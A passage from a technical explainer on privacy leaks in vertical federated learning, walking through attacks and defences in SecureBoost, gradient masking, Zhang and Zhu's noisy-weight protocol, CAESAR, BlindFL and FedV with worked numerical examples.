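Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos use trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read. In one version only the bank has this hardware, and in the other both parties do. The hardware decrypts the sums, picks the best question and reveals only that. They also replace Paillier with much faster encryption. With 100,000 rows, training took about 320 seconds instead of 1,697, and the parties exchanged 9 or 33 megabytes instead of 307. The drawback is that both firms have to trust the hardware, as they would with a coordinator running inside it.

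In Zhang and colleagues' method, the shop calculates the sums itself from gradients that the bank has disguised with noise. The shop designs the noise to cancel out in the sum it needs. In their example, four of eight people are 18 or younger, and the noise for these four is 0.6667, −1.1506, 0.4207 and 0.0632, which adds to zero. The shop sends the bank several such lists of noise, and the bank mixes them in random proportions before adding them to the gradients, so that the shop can't subtract the noise.

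But the bank sees the noise and could look for entries that add up to zero, which is again a subset-sum problem. The shop therefore adds a little noise that does not cancel, so the sum in the example is off by 0.0292. Under a strict privacy setting, attackers guessed labels with 51% accuracy and features with 52%. Training was 4.8 to 6.7 times as fast on the datasets that Zhang and colleagues highlight, apparently compared with encryption.

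None of these fixes hides which customers go left and right at each node. Cheng and colleagues thought the bank could not avoid learning this unless predictions became much slower. The shop learns it for the nodes that use its own features, and customers in the same leaf tend to have the same label. *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) shows how a shop can use this to infer labels. The shop links customers who share a leaf, finds tightly linked groups, and combines the groups with its own features to sort customers by label.

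*Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another family of protocols, in which the feature party sends the label party the order of its customers directly, usually with some protection such as added noise. In SecureBoost, the bank has to infer this information.

### Yes/no columns in a neural network

Binary features are also easier to recover from activations. In *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues study a shop whose part of the network is a single linear layer. The bank sees the unencrypted activations Z = XW, but not the shop's features X or weights W. It doesn't need the shop's weight gradient for the attack.

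In general, the bank can't recover X from Z, because of the same rotations that hide the shop's features in logistic regression. Ye and colleagues prove this for layers with any number of outputs, even if the bank sends false error signals. But a rotation usually turns a column of 0s and 1s into a column of other numbers, so a bank that knows some features are binary can rule out most rotations.

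Suppose that the shop has two features, store card and number of purchases, and that the records of four customers are (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 0). With weights that the bank doesn't know, the layer produces the activations (3, 0), (3, −3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each of the shop's columns is some weighted sum of the two activation columns, provided that the layer has at least as many outputs as features and its weights are independent. The bank looks for a weighted sum that contains only 0s and 1s. It needs to try only the possible values for the first two customers, since these determine the weights:

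| Guess for the first two customers | Weights on the two activations | Values for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, −1/3 | −1/3, −2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Only the first guess works, so the store-card column is 1, 0, 1, 1. The bank hasn't learned the purchase counts.

With d features, the bank has to try 2^d − 1 guesses, however many customers there are. Ye and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a column exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. They show that a fast method would also solve Exact Cover quickly, a classic hard problem of choosing sets from a collection so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen set. The difficulty matters only when d is large. Ten features require 1,023 guesses and 30 require about a billion, but 60 require too many to try.

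On six datasets where the shop had between 6 and 12 features, the attack recovered every binary feature perfectly. One dataset stored a category as four yes/no columns. The attack found these columns and all their sums, 15 in total, which is enough to reconstruct the category.

Adding random noise to the activations gave limited protection. On a forest-cover dataset, the attack was still 92% accurate under moderate noise. The strongest noise reduced that to 67% but also lowered the model's accuracy from 95.3% to 77.8%. These attack figures do not account for how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the more common value.

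Ye and colleagues propose a defence in which the shop compresses its real features slightly, so that their columns no longer fit exactly, and adds columns of random 0s and 1s. The attack then finds the fake columns instead. With one fake column, an attacker who kept only the customers with a 0 in it still recovered the real feature with 94% accuracy on one dataset and 98% on another. The defence therefore adds enough fake columns to give every customer a different pattern of 0s and 1s, and 15 columns are enough for 30,000 customers. The defence changed model accuracy by between −2.9 and +0.3 percentage points and made training about 10% slower.

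The fake columns block that attack, but the real column apparently still fits almost exactly. With 10 real features and 15 fake ones, a bank could feasibly try all of the roughly 17 million guesses and look for a column that fits well but not perfectly. Ye and colleagues don't report testing such a search.

The attack needs a linear relationship between features and activations, so it fails if the shop's part of the network includes a nonlinear layer. Encrypting each party's activations does not always stop it. Ye and colleagues point out that a bank that sees only the sum of all parties' activations, as in the BlindFL system, can search that sum in the same way, where d is now the total number of features across all parties.

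## Does masking the gradient before decryption stop the leak?

Masking hides the gradient from the key holder, but the party that owns the weights still gets the true gradient and can try to solve it for the other party's errors. In Baidu's protocol, the shop adds a mask to its encrypted gradient, the bank decrypts the masked gradient, and the shop subtracts the mask.

In the loan example, the residuals are encoded as 731 and −622 and the purchase counts are 2 and 3, so the gradient is 2 × 731 − 3 × 622 = −404. Paillier's numbers wrap round at the end of their range. The real range is hundreds of digits long, but this example uses 0 to 9,999, so −404 becomes 9,596. The shop picks 7,218 as its mask. Adding it gives 16,814, which wraps round to 6,814, the only number the bank sees when it decrypts. The shop then subtracts 7,218 from 6,814 to recover −404.

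The bank therefore gets no equation for the shop's purchase counts, but the shop still gets the same equation for the residuals as it would without a mask. Yang and colleagues accept this in their security analysis and rely on "careful boundary condition checking", which presumably means keeping the batch larger than the shop's number of features.

Other protocols use the same mask with a different key holder. In the version that Hu and colleagues study, each firm masks its own gradient and the other firm decrypts it. In the one that Liu, Zou and colleagues attack, a coordinator decrypts the masked gradients of all the parties. Masking helps against collusion in this second version. In Weng and colleagues' reverse multiplication attack, the coordinator gives the bank the shop's partial scores and gradients. With masks, a dishonest coordinator could still decrypt the scores but could not supply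 the gradients, so rotations would still hide the shop's features in logistic regression. Masking gives no protection against Liu, Zou and colleagues' own attack on the labels, because the attacker removes the mask.

Fu and colleagues go further and argue that a feature party should not learn even the signs of its own gradient or weights. A party that knows its weights can compute its own partial scores. Because training fits the total scores to the labels, these partial scores often predict the labels well. Masking the gradient does not prevent this if the party can remove the mask.

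### When does a mask hide the gradient completely?

In the example, the bank decrypted 6,814. If the true gradient were 500, the mask would have been 6,314, and if it were −3,000, the mask would have been 9,814. For every possible gradient, exactly one mask gives 6,814. If the shop draws its mask uniformly from the whole range, each mask has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the bank is equally likely to see 6,814 whatever the gradient is. The bank therefore learns nothing about the gradient from the decrypted number, however much computing power it has. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, works on the same principle.

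The published protocols don't fully specify how to generate the masks. Yang and colleagues call theirs a random number, and Hu and colleagues use a vector of random integers without giving a range. No one can draw uniformly from all integers, so the strength of the mask depends on the distribution the programmer chooses.

Suppose the programmer uses ordinary decimal numbers instead, the gradient always lies between −1 and 1, and the mask is uniform between −10 and 10. If the bank decrypts a sum of 10.6, the gradient must be at least 0.6. In general, if the gradient lies between −B and B and the mask is uniform between −M and M, a sum within M − B of zero fits every possible gradient equally well, and a sum further out rules some of them out. The chance of a revealing sum is B/M, which is one in ten here and becomes negligible if M is much larger than B. With a mask 40 bits longer than the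 gradient, only about one entry in a trillion would reveal anything.

Small masks also fail over time, because the shop's features stay the same from round to round. If a customer's feature is 3 and the residual stays at 0.5, the gradient entry is always 1.5. The shop adds a fresh mask between −10 and 10 each time, but after 10,000 rounds the masks average out to within about 0.06 of zero. The bank can then divide the average sum by 0.5 to get the feature to within about 0.12. Using the midpoint between the largest and smallest sums instead typically gives the feature to within 0.003. If there are many customers and the residuals change, the bank can estimate the features by linear regression of the decrypted sums on its known residuals. If the shop drew a fresh mask from the whole range each time, the sums would be pure noise and the regression would reveal nothing.

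The programmer also can't make the decimal masks very large, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. Adding a mask of 100 million to −0.404 gives 100 million, and subtracting the mask then gives zero. Integers that wrap around avoid this rounding error.

The shop also has to encrypt the mask before adding it. Every Paillier ciphertext contains a random factor chosen by the encrypting party, and the bank, which holds the key, can extract it. If the shop added the mask unencrypted to save time, the random factor of the result would be the product of the bank's own factors, each raised to the power of a customer's feature value. The bank could then test guesses for the features against that product, regardless of the mask's value. For a yes/no column and a batch of 20, this takes about a million guesses. Baidu's protocol and the one that Hu and colleagues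 study both add a freshly encrypted mask, which brings in a new random factor.

### Why can't the shop use the same mask twice?

If two rounds share a mask, the bank can subtract one decrypted sum from the other and the mask disappears. Suppose that two customers have feature values of 2 and 1 and that the bank's errors for them are (0.4, −0.6), then (0.3, −0.5), then (0.2, −0.1). The gradients are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. With a mask of 7 in all three rounds, the bank decrypts 7.2, 7.1 and 7.3. It subtracts the second and third rounds from the first to get

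- 0.1a₁ − 0.1a₂ = 0.1
- 0.2a₁ − 0.5a₂ = −0.1

and the solution is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. A repeated mask is just one more unknown, so it costs the bank one extra round. The same thing happens if the shop uses one mask for all the entries of a single gradient. The bank can then compare columns and find, for instance, how much customers' purchases differ from their store visits.

The mask shouldn't be longer than necessary, because a malicious shop can use a long one to hide extra equations packed into a ciphertext. A mask 40 bits longer than the gradient is probably the best compromise, since it hides the gradient nearly as well as a full-range mask and leaves little room for extra equations.

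### Zhang and Zhu's protocol

To keep the true gradient from its owner as well, the key holder must add noise that the owner can't remove. The noise then ends up in the weights, so the parties have to cancel its effects in later steps. Zhang and Zhu designed such a protocol for a neural network in 2020.

In their setting, the shop has all the features and the bank has only the labels. They call the feature party "active" and the label party "passive", the reverse of the usual names. The shop runs every layer except the last on its own unencrypted data. The bank holds the last layer, which turns the shop's activations into one score per class. In the image experiments, this layer takes 84 activations and outputs ten scores. This time the shop holds the private key.

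Let A be the activations, with one row per customer, and W the weights of the last layer. The scores are Z = AW, the error signals D are the predicted probabilities minus the labels, and the weight gradient is G = AᵀD. Since the bank knows D and the shop knows A, Zhang and Zhu have to hide G from both.

Their solution is to let the bank train with the wrong weights. The bank stores W̃ = W + N, where N is noise that only the shop knows. In each step, the bank uses random masks M₁ and M₂, and the shop adds some new noise R to the total. Going forwards through the network:

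1. The shop encrypts its activations and sends Enc(A).
2. The bank multiplies them by its noisy weights, adds a mask and sends back Enc(AW̃ + M₁).
3. The shop decrypts this, subtracts AN and returns the result unencrypted. Since AW̃ − AN = AW, the result is AW + M₁.
4. The bank subtracts M₁, which leaves the true scores, and computes the error signals D.

Going backwards:

5. The bank computes the encrypted gradient from Enc(A) and D, adds a mask and sends Enc(G + M₂).
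6. The shop decrypts this, draws the new noise R and returns G + M₂ − R/η, where η is the learning rate. It also sends Enc(N), the encrypted total of its earlier noise.
7. The bank subtracts M₂ and updates its weights with what remains:

W̃ − η(G − R/η) = W̃ − ηG + R = (W − ηG) + (N + R).

The first bracket contains the weights that ordinary training would produce, and the second contains the new total noise. The shop replaces N with N + R, and the next step can begin the same way.

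8. The shop needs to know how the loss changes with its activations, so that it can train its own layers. The correct derivatives are DWᵀ, but the bank has only W̃. It therefore computes DW̃ᵀ from its weights before the update, subtracts D · Enc(N)ᵀ, and gets Enc(DWᵀ).
9. The shop decrypts these derivatives and trains its own layers as usual.

The bank never has to multiply two encrypted numbers, because its noisy weights are unencrypted.

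Zhang and Zhu's formulas need two corrections to work. The formulas define the error signals as labels minus predictions and then subtract the gradient from the weights, which would increase the loss. The update line also multiplies the gradient, but not the noise, by the learning rate, so the noise would not equal R.

### One step with numbers

Suppose there is one customer, who repaid the loan and has activations (2, 1), and the model has a single logistic output. The true weights are (1, −1) and the noise so far is (3, −2), so the bank stores their sum, (4, −3). The learning rate is 0.1. The bank's masks are 10 for the score and (5, −8) for the gradient. The shop's new noise is (0.3, 0.2), which becomes (3, 2) when divided by the learning rate.

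| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank computes the noisy score and adds its mask | 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 + 10 | 15 |
| Shop removes the effect of its noise | 15 − (2 × 3 − 1 × 2) | 11 |
| Bank removes its mask | 11 − 10 | 1, the true score |
| Bank computes the error | 0.731 − 0 | 0.731 |
| Bank computes the encrypted gradient and adds its mask | (1.462, 0.731) + (5, −8) | (6.462, −7.269) |
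| Shop decrypts it and subtracts its noise | (6.462, −7.269) − (3, 2) | (3.462, −9.269) |
| Bank removes its mask | (3.462, −9.269) − (5, −8) | (−1.538, −1.269) |
| Bank updates its noisy weights | (4, −3) − 0.1 × (−1.538, −1.269) | (4.154, −2.873) |
| Bank computes the encrypted derivatives | 0.731 × (4, −3) − 0.731 × (3, −2) | (0.731, −0.731) |

The shop's total noise is now (3.3, −1.8). Subtracting it from the bank's new weights gives (0.854, −1.073), the same result as ordinary training, (1, −1) − 0.1 × (1.462, 0.731).

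### How good is the noise?

The algebra works for any noise, but the protection depends heavily on three choices about the noise. Zhang and Zhu do not specify its size or distribution.

The bank needs a separate mask for every customer's scores. The shop knows its activations A and decrypts AW̃ + M₁. If every row of the mask M₁ were the same, the shop could subtract one customer's row from another's to cancel the mask and get equations for the noisy weights W̃ alone. With 84 activations per customer, 85 customers would normally be enough to solve them. The shop would then subtract the noise N to find the true weights W, and could use them to recover every customer's errors D from the derivatives DWᵀ.

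The shop's noise R cannot come from the whole range, as the bank's masks can, because the bank multiplies the noisy gradient by the learning rate before the noise is removed. This gives wrong results for numbers that have wrapped round. In the range of 10,000, for example, 12,000 becomes 2,000, and a tenth of that is 200 instead of 1,200. The parties could avoid the problem by adding up unscaled gradients and applying the learning rate only after the noise has cancelled. As published, the protocol needs noise that is large compared with the gradient but small enough for the computer to handle accurately. The total noise in the weights grows with every step, but the bank sees each G − R/η separately, so only that step's noise hides the gradient.

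The total noise should not start at zero either, because the bank would then know the exact weights in the first step. Zhang and Zhu warn that a bank with both the weights and the scores could recover the activations by linear regression. One step gives only ten equations for a customer's 84 activations, so an honest bank would need nine sets of weights while the activations stayed the same. But a malicious bank could send the shop a masked activation instead of a masked score in step 2, and get it back unchanged because there would be no noise to subtract. The shop shouldn't choose the starting weights alone, because it could then solve the first derivatives for the errors. Each party could contribute part of the starting weights, with the shop adding its noise to its own part before sending it.

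### What the parties still learn

Even with ideal noise, the shop decrypts DWᵀ, which has a separate row of derivatives for each customer. A larger batch doesn't protect these rows, because they are never added together. The 2022 survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues separates protocols that give the feature party a gradient for each example from those that give it only the sum for a batch. Zhang and Zhu's protocol belongs in the first, more exposed group, even though every message about the weight gradient carries a mask or noise.

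In the worked example, the shop can find nearly everything that the bank's masks are supposed to hide. It decrypts the derivatives (0.731, −0.731). With a single output, these are the customer's error multiplied by the weights, so the weights must be c × (1, −1) for some number c. The shop's activations are (2, 1), so the score is also c, and the error is 0.731/c. If the customer repaid, the error is the predicted probability:

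1/(1 + e^(−c)) = 0.731/c.

The only solution is c = 1 if the customer repaid and c = −1 if the customer defaulted. This leaves the shop with two explanations. Either the weights are (1, −1) and the customer repaid, or they are (−1, 1) and the customer defaulted. Adding more customers doesn't rule out either explanation, because the two differ only in which class is which. One known label would show which is right, and so would the fact that defaults are rare. A bias in the last layer would add an unknown, but a few more customers would probably determine it.

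With ten classes, the shop can't read off the weights this way, but it can try to fit them. It knows the activations and the derivatives, and every customer's derivatives depend on the same 840 weights and on that customer's label. A batch of 128 customers gives the shop 10,752 derivatives. They aren't all independent, but there should be more than enough to determine the weights, apart from ambiguities such as the order of the classes. The methods that compare the directions of error signals are simpler and need only a known example of each class.

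Masking also leaves the shop with a trained network. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model completion attack, which needs a few labelled examples. Against undefended split training, the attack inferred 79% of labels on handwritten digits. Starting from an untrained network, it inferred 38%, so most of the gap came from what the feature party's layers had learned. Zhang and Zhu's shop ends up with the same layers as it would in ordinary training, since the noise cancels exactly. It has every layer except the final linear one that turns its activations into class scores, so a few labelled examples would probably be enough for the attack to work.

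The bank learns less. It gets the true scores, which it needs in order to compute the loss, but only noisy weights and noisy gradients:

| | Bank (label party) | Shop (feature party and key holder) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations A | encrypted only | yes |
| Weights W of the last layer | with the shop's noise | hidden at first, but the derivatives can reveal them |
| Scores Z | yes | with the bank's mask |
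| Error signals D | yes | hidden at first, but the derivatives can reveal them |
| Weight gradient G | with the shop's noise | with the bank's mask |
| Derivatives DWᵀ for each customer | encrypted only | yes |

The bank gets ten scores for each customer at every step, and from them it can still tell which of the shop's customers resemble each other. The bank has no features of its own in this setting, so the scores depend only on the shop's data. Fu and colleagues would not let the label party see such values, but here the label party is the bank, which could hardly train or use the model without them.

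### Accuracy and speed

Zhang and Zhu measured accuracy and speed but did not test any attacks. On the MNIST digits, their protocol reached an accuracy of 0.970, compared with 0.969 for GELU-Net, an earlier system that also exchanges encrypted values to compute the nonlinear steps. CryptoNets, which replaces the nonlinear functions with squares so it can compute them under encryption, reached 0.919. Results on three small tabular datasets were similar, with the new protocol always within 0.002 of GELU-Net. Zhang and Zhu describe the protocol as lossless but don't report a comparison with unencrypted training. The algebra supports their claim, because the noise cancels apart from rounding.

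The speed test timed a single prediction on two desktop computers joined by a fast local network. With LeNet-5, a small neural network for images, the new protocol took 0.058 seconds and GELU-Net took 7.855, about 135 times as long. With a neural network that had only one convolutional layer, the times were 0.058 and 3.844 seconds, a factor of 66. The protocol encrypts only the 84 activations before the last layer, so its time hardly changes with the neural network or the size of the image. It took 0.059 seconds on colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values as the digits. A simple linear classifier working on encrypted pixels took 0.589 seconds on the digits and 2.703 on the photographs.

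These times don't include training, which also requires the shop to encrypt its noise for every weight and to decrypt the gradient and the derivatives. Tan and colleagues measured training time in the VMask paper, using Paillier with a 1,024-bit key. The table shows the seconds taken for one pass over the training data.

| Network and data | Ordinary split training | Zhang and Zhu's protocol |
|---|---|---|
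| Three-layer network, digits stored as a table | 1.9 | 2,600 |
| LeNet-5, clothing images | 4.1 | 2,600 |
| VGG13, photographs in 100 classes | 8.5 | 85,000 |
| ResNet18, photographs in 10 classes | 14 | 2,200 |
| DistilBERT, short questions | 80 | 4,200 |

The protocol made training about 50 to 10,000 times slower. VGG13 slowed the most, probably in part because the encrypted layer has to handle 100 classes. It took about 44 days to reach the target accuracy, compared with six minutes for ordinary training. A 2,048-bit key, which Hu and colleagues treat as normal in practice, would make training even slower. The protocol was still faster than Fu and colleagues' BlindFL in most of these tests, and about a thousand times faster for the three-layer network. Tan and colleagues compared the protocol only on speed and left it out of their main comparison of defences against label inference.

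### Did anyone use it or attack it?

FATE, WeBank's open-source framework, adopted the design. Its 2021 documentation page, *Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, cites Zhang and Zhu and describes the same exchange of masks and accumulated noise. The signs on that page are consistent. The stored weights are the true weights minus the noise, and the shop adds the missing part back during the forward pass. FATE also lets the bank have its own features and bottom model, and put further layers on top of the shared one.

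According to the page, the framework will "reveal no information of each private data provider". This is wrong, because the shop in FATE also decrypts its own derivatives and passes them to its bottom model. The extra layers make labels harder to read from the derivatives, but the length and direction methods can still work for two classes. FATE offers one defence against label inference, the confusional autoencoder that Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed in their attack paper, but it is off by default. FATE also puts the whole dataset into a single batch by default, which makes the weight gradient harder to solve but does not hide the derivatives.

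FATE 2.0 has a new framework for vertical neural networks. FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial* describes two kinds of protection. One combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption in the layer that joins the parties' activations, but still sends gradients back to the feature party's bottom model. The other, FedPass, changes the scale and bias of a layer's outputs using private values called passports. In the VMask tests, FedPass barely affected the model completion attack, which inferred 76% of the labels for handwritten digits with FedPass and 79% without it.

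No published attack appears to target Zhang and Zhu's protocol by name. Attackers don't need a new one, because existing methods for inferring labels from error signals and from trained bottom models use only what the protocol gives the shop. The shop's activations are better protected, though nobody seems to have tested how much noise protecting them requires in practice.

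## Can the parties train without either of them seeing the gradient?

In the masking protocols, the key holder decrypts a masked gradient and sends it back, and the owner of the weights subtracts the mask. If the key holder keeps the masked gradient instead, one party has the masked gradient and the other has the mask, so neither can work out the gradient alone. The parties can also store the weights in two pieces and update them without combining the pieces.

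### Splitting a number in two

This technique is additive secret sharing. Suppose numbers wrap round at 10,000, as in the masking example, and the shop wants to split the number 42 between itself and the bank. It picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 6,150, and sends it to the bank. It keeps 42 − 6,150 = −6,108, which wraps round to 3,892. The two pieces, called shares, add up to 10,042, which wraps round to 42. Each share on its own reveals nothing, for the same reason that a full-range mask hides a gradient. To add two shared numbers, each party adds the shares it holds, without exchanging any messages.

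The parties can also turn an encrypted number into two shares. In the loan example, the encoded residuals are 731 and −622 and the purchase counts are 2 and 3, so the gradient is 731 × 2 − 622 × 3 = −404, which wraps round to 9,596.

1. The bank encrypts the residuals, and the shop computes Enc(9,596) from them.
2. The shop picks a random number, 7,218, subtracts it under encryption and sends the bank Enc(2,378).
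3. The bank decrypts 2,378 and keeps it.

The shares 7,218 and 2,378 add up to 9,596, which stands for a gradient of −0.404. Suppose the weight is 0.1, stored with four decimal places as 1,000 and split into 4,300 for the shop and 6,700 for the bank. The gradient has three decimal places, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each party only has to subtract its gradient share from its weight share. The shop gets 4,300 − 7,218, which wraps round to 7,082, and the bank gets 6,700 − 2,378 = 4,322. These add up to 11,404, which wraps round to 1,404 and stands for 0.1404. Ordinary training gives the same weight, 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.404.

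### CAESAR

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing*, built a protocol for logistic regression on this conversion and called it CAESAR. It has two parties, no coordinator, and a key pair for each party. Before training, each party splits its starting weights and sends one share to the other. Every batch then takes five steps:

1. **Scores.** The shop multiplies its features by its own share of its weights. The bank encrypts the other share and sends it, the shop multiplies that by its features too, and the parties convert the encrypted result into shares. They do the same for the bank's features with the roles reversed. Each party adds up its pieces and has a share of every customer's full score.
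2. **Probabilities.** A cubic polynomial, q₀ + q₁z + q₂z³, replaces the logistic curve. If the shop's share of a score is s and the bank's is t, then z³ = s³ + 3s²t + 3st² + t³. The shop sends s, s² and s³ encrypted with its own key. The bank knows t, so it can compute the encrypted probabilities with additions and known multipliers. The parties convert these into shares.
3. **Residuals.** The bank subtracts the labels from its shares of the probabilities.
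4. **Gradients.** For the shop's gradient, the shop multiplies its own shares of the residuals by its features. The bank sends its shares encrypted, and the shop multiplies those as well. For its own gradient, the bank works with the probabilities encrypted under the shop's key. The parties convert both results into shares.
5. **Update.** Each party updates its shares of all the weights.

After the last batch, the parties exchange shares, and each learns the final weights for its own features. Until then, neither party has G or D, and the bank doesn't even see the scores.

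As with masks, the random number in a conversion must be much longer than the number it hides. As written, CAESAR draws it from the same 64-bit range as the shares, but a feature multiplied by a 64-bit share can be longer than 64 bits. In the small example, suppose the bank's share of a weight is 8,000 and a customer made 3 purchases, so the encrypted product is 24,000. If the shop subtracts 4,300, the bank decrypts 19,700. The bank knows that the shop subtracted at most 9,999, so the product lies between 19,700 and 29,699, and 3 is the only purchase count that fits. The published security proof does not rule out this leak because it counts the bank's share as a legitimate output, without any analysis of what the share reveals. The shop can prevent the leak with little extra computation by subtracting a far longer number, which fits within a 2,048-bit key, and both parties can cut their shares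 down to 64 bits afterwards.

### Why not share the data too?

SecureML, a system from 2017, splits the features and labels themselves into shares. This hides everything, but it is slow on tables that are mostly zeros, which companies often have. For example, CAESAR was tested on data from Ant, a Chinese payments company, and a merchant that uses its service. The two tables have 100,200 columns in total, and only about 0.02% of the entries are nonzero, or roughly 20 per row. A share of zero looks like any other random number, so after sharing, the computers have to process all 100,200 entries in each row. Skipping the zeros would reveal where they are. Fu and colleagues point out a similar problem with categories. A neural network usually looks up a category in a table of learned numbers, and it can't do this when neither party knows the row number.

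Each multiplication of two shared numbers also needs a new "Beaver triple", a set of random numbers u, v and u × v that the parties must share in advance.

In CAESAR the features stay with their owner, and the parties send only weights, gradients and a few numbers per customer. For a batch of b customers and d features, they send 7b + 2d encrypted numbers. With a million customers, 100,000 features and batches of 4,096, CAESAR sends about 56 million numbers per pass over the data, while SecureML sends about 400 billion. Each encrypted number is 32 times as long as a 64-bit share, so SecureML sends around 220 times as much data as CAESAR.

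The measured times fit this estimate fairly well. On Ant's data, with a connection of 10 megabits per second, a pass took CAESAR 7.72 hours and SecureML 1,005 hours, not counting the time to prepare the triples. CAESAR's advantage shrinks with faster connections and with smaller batches, which make the parties exchange weights more often. With batches of 1,024, CAESAR was 40 times as fast as SecureML at 10 megabits per second and 13 times as fast at 40 megabits per second.

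The merchant's data improved Ant's fraud detection. With alarm thresholds set so that 90% of alarms were correct, the joint model caught 36% of risky transactions, compared with 26% for a model trained on Ant's data alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues couldn't compare the joint model with one trained in the ordinary way on the combined tables, because the two firms weren't able to combine them.

### What each party must not see

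For BlindFL, Fu and colleagues began by listing the values that would leak something. Using the bank and shop as before, the list comes to this:

| Value | Hidden from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's partial activations | both | The shop could predict labels from them, and the bank could see which customers are alike |
| Total activations | shop | Training fits them to the labels |
| Error signals | shop | They point in opposite directions for different labels |
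| Derivatives for values that depend only on the shop's features | bank | They carry similar information to the values themselves |
| Bank's partial activations and weights | both | The bank could subtract its part from the total and get the shop's part |
| Each party's weights and gradients | the other party | They show which features matter, and gradients can leak data |
| Shop's weights and gradient, even their signs | the shop itself | They show how its features relate to the labels |

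The bank sees the total activations Z and the error signals D, because it runs the rest of the network and computes the loss.

To meet these requirements, the parties jointly run the first layer, called a "federated source layer". Each weight matrix is the sum of two shares, one held by each firm. To compute Z, each party multiplies its features by its own share directly and by an encrypted copy of the other share. The parties then convert the encrypted products into shares. The shop sends its part of the sum to the bank, which adds the two parts to get Z. In the backward pass, the bank sends the encrypted error signals and the shop computes its encrypted gradient. They convert the gradient into shares and update the weights as in CAESAR. A second version of the layer also splits the lookup tables for categories.

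Fu and colleagues tested how well the shop could predict labels. When the shop owned its weights, as in ordinary split training, its partial scores on one public dataset reached an AUC of about 0.9, only 0.06 below the full model. With BlindFL, predictions from the shop's share of the weights were no better than guessing. When the researchers split the starting weights but let the shop read its gradient, its predictions were still accurate, because its share included everything the model learned in training and only the starting weights were hidden.

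### What the proof covers

BlindFL's security proof uses simulation, the standard method in cryptography. For each party, the proof describes a program that uses only that party's inputs and permitted outputs to generate fake messages the party can't tell from the real ones. The party therefore learns nothing from the real messages that it couldn't compute from its own inputs and outputs. The proof covers one semi-honest party at a time.

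It doesn't show that the outputs are harmless, and the bank's outputs include Z. Fu and colleagues address this with a theorem that infinitely many tables of shop features fit the bank's Z and D. The theorem covers only one batch, though, and the bank sees the same customers again in later passes.

BlindFL lets the bank compute its own gradient unencrypted, so the bank knows how much its weights have changed, though not what they are. For example, a customer's total score might rise from 1.0 to 1.6 between two passes. If the bank's only feature has the value 2 for this customer and its weight has risen by 0.1, the bank's part of the score has risen by 0.2, so the shop's part has risen by 0.4. The bank can do this for every customer and use the changes to tell which of the shop's customers are alike, which the list was meant to prevent. The version for categories avoids this leak because the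 parties keep the bank's gradient in shares too.

As Ye and colleagues showed, the bank can also search the total activations for yes/no columns.

### How fast is BlindFL?

The table shows how many seconds the matrix multiplications take for one batch of 128 customers. The last column is for a variant of SecureML in which an outside helper prepares the triples.

| Columns | Nonzero per row | BlindFL | SecureML | SecureML with helper |
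|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| 123 | 14 | 0.018 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| 62,000 | 80 | 1.817 | over 1,800 | 0.364 |
| 1 million | 14 | 0.038 | out of memory | 4.727 |
| 10 million | 12 | 0.034 | out of memory | 47.083 |

BlindFL's running time hardly depends on the number of columns as long as most entries are zero. The last row is an advertising dataset with 100 million customers, for which a full pass would take about seven hours. For small tables, the helper makes SecureML faster, but the firms have to find one that colludes with neither of them. The two test machines were connected at 10 gigabits per second, a thousand times as fast as in CAESAR's main comparison, so BlindFL would be slower between most firms.

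### Letting an outsider see the gradient

Some protocols keep the gradient from both firms by giving it to a third party. In *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning* (Wang and Wu, 2021), both firms encrypt their data with the third party's key, and the third party holds the model and decrypts the gradient. The firms learn nothing about the weights during training, but the third party is in the same position as Hardy and colleagues' coordinator.

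FedV, a system for several firms, uses functional encryption, in which a decryption key reveals only the result of one particular calculation. An aggregator holds the model's weights and sends each firm its part. The firms return encrypted partial scores, and a trusted key issuer gives the aggregator a key that reveals only the sum of those scores minus the labels, which is each customer's prediction error. The firms also send their encrypted features. With a second key, the aggregator obtains the gradient, which is the sum of the features multiplied by those errors.

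The aggregator therefore has both D and G, so it can solve for the features just as a label party that decrypts the gradient can. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Quadratic Functional Encryption for Secure Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, also point out that the aggregator can use a key from one round on data encrypted in another. This makes the attack much faster, because each key adds one equation per column to every batch. With batches of 256 rows, keys from 256 different batches would normally be enough to recover all the features.

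Their own scheme uses a more powerful kind of functional encryption that can decrypt sums of products of two encrypted numbers. The firms encrypt their features and labels. In every round, the key issuer creates new keys for the aggregator, one for each entry of the gradient. The aggregator never sees the prediction errors, and the firms never see the weights.

However, the aggregator still sees the gradient, which for linear regression is XᵀXw − Xᵀy up to a constant factor. The aggregator knows w, so if the batch stays the same, it can solve for XᵀX and Xᵀy after enough rounds. XᵀX contains the inner product of every pair of columns, including pairs from different firms. For a large batch these are only summary statistics, but for a batch of one they reveal the customer's whole record up to its sign. The key issuer also learns more than it should. To request keys, the aggregator sends the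 issuer coefficients that include the current weights, and the issuer can work out the gradient from how the weights change.

### What secret sharing leaves open

**The final model.** When CAESAR opens the weights at the end, the shop can compute its partial scores and predict labels from them, as in Fu and colleagues' test. It also learns the sum of all the gradients. It chose its own starting weights, so it knows the total change, which is

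w_end − w_start = −ηX₂ᵀs,

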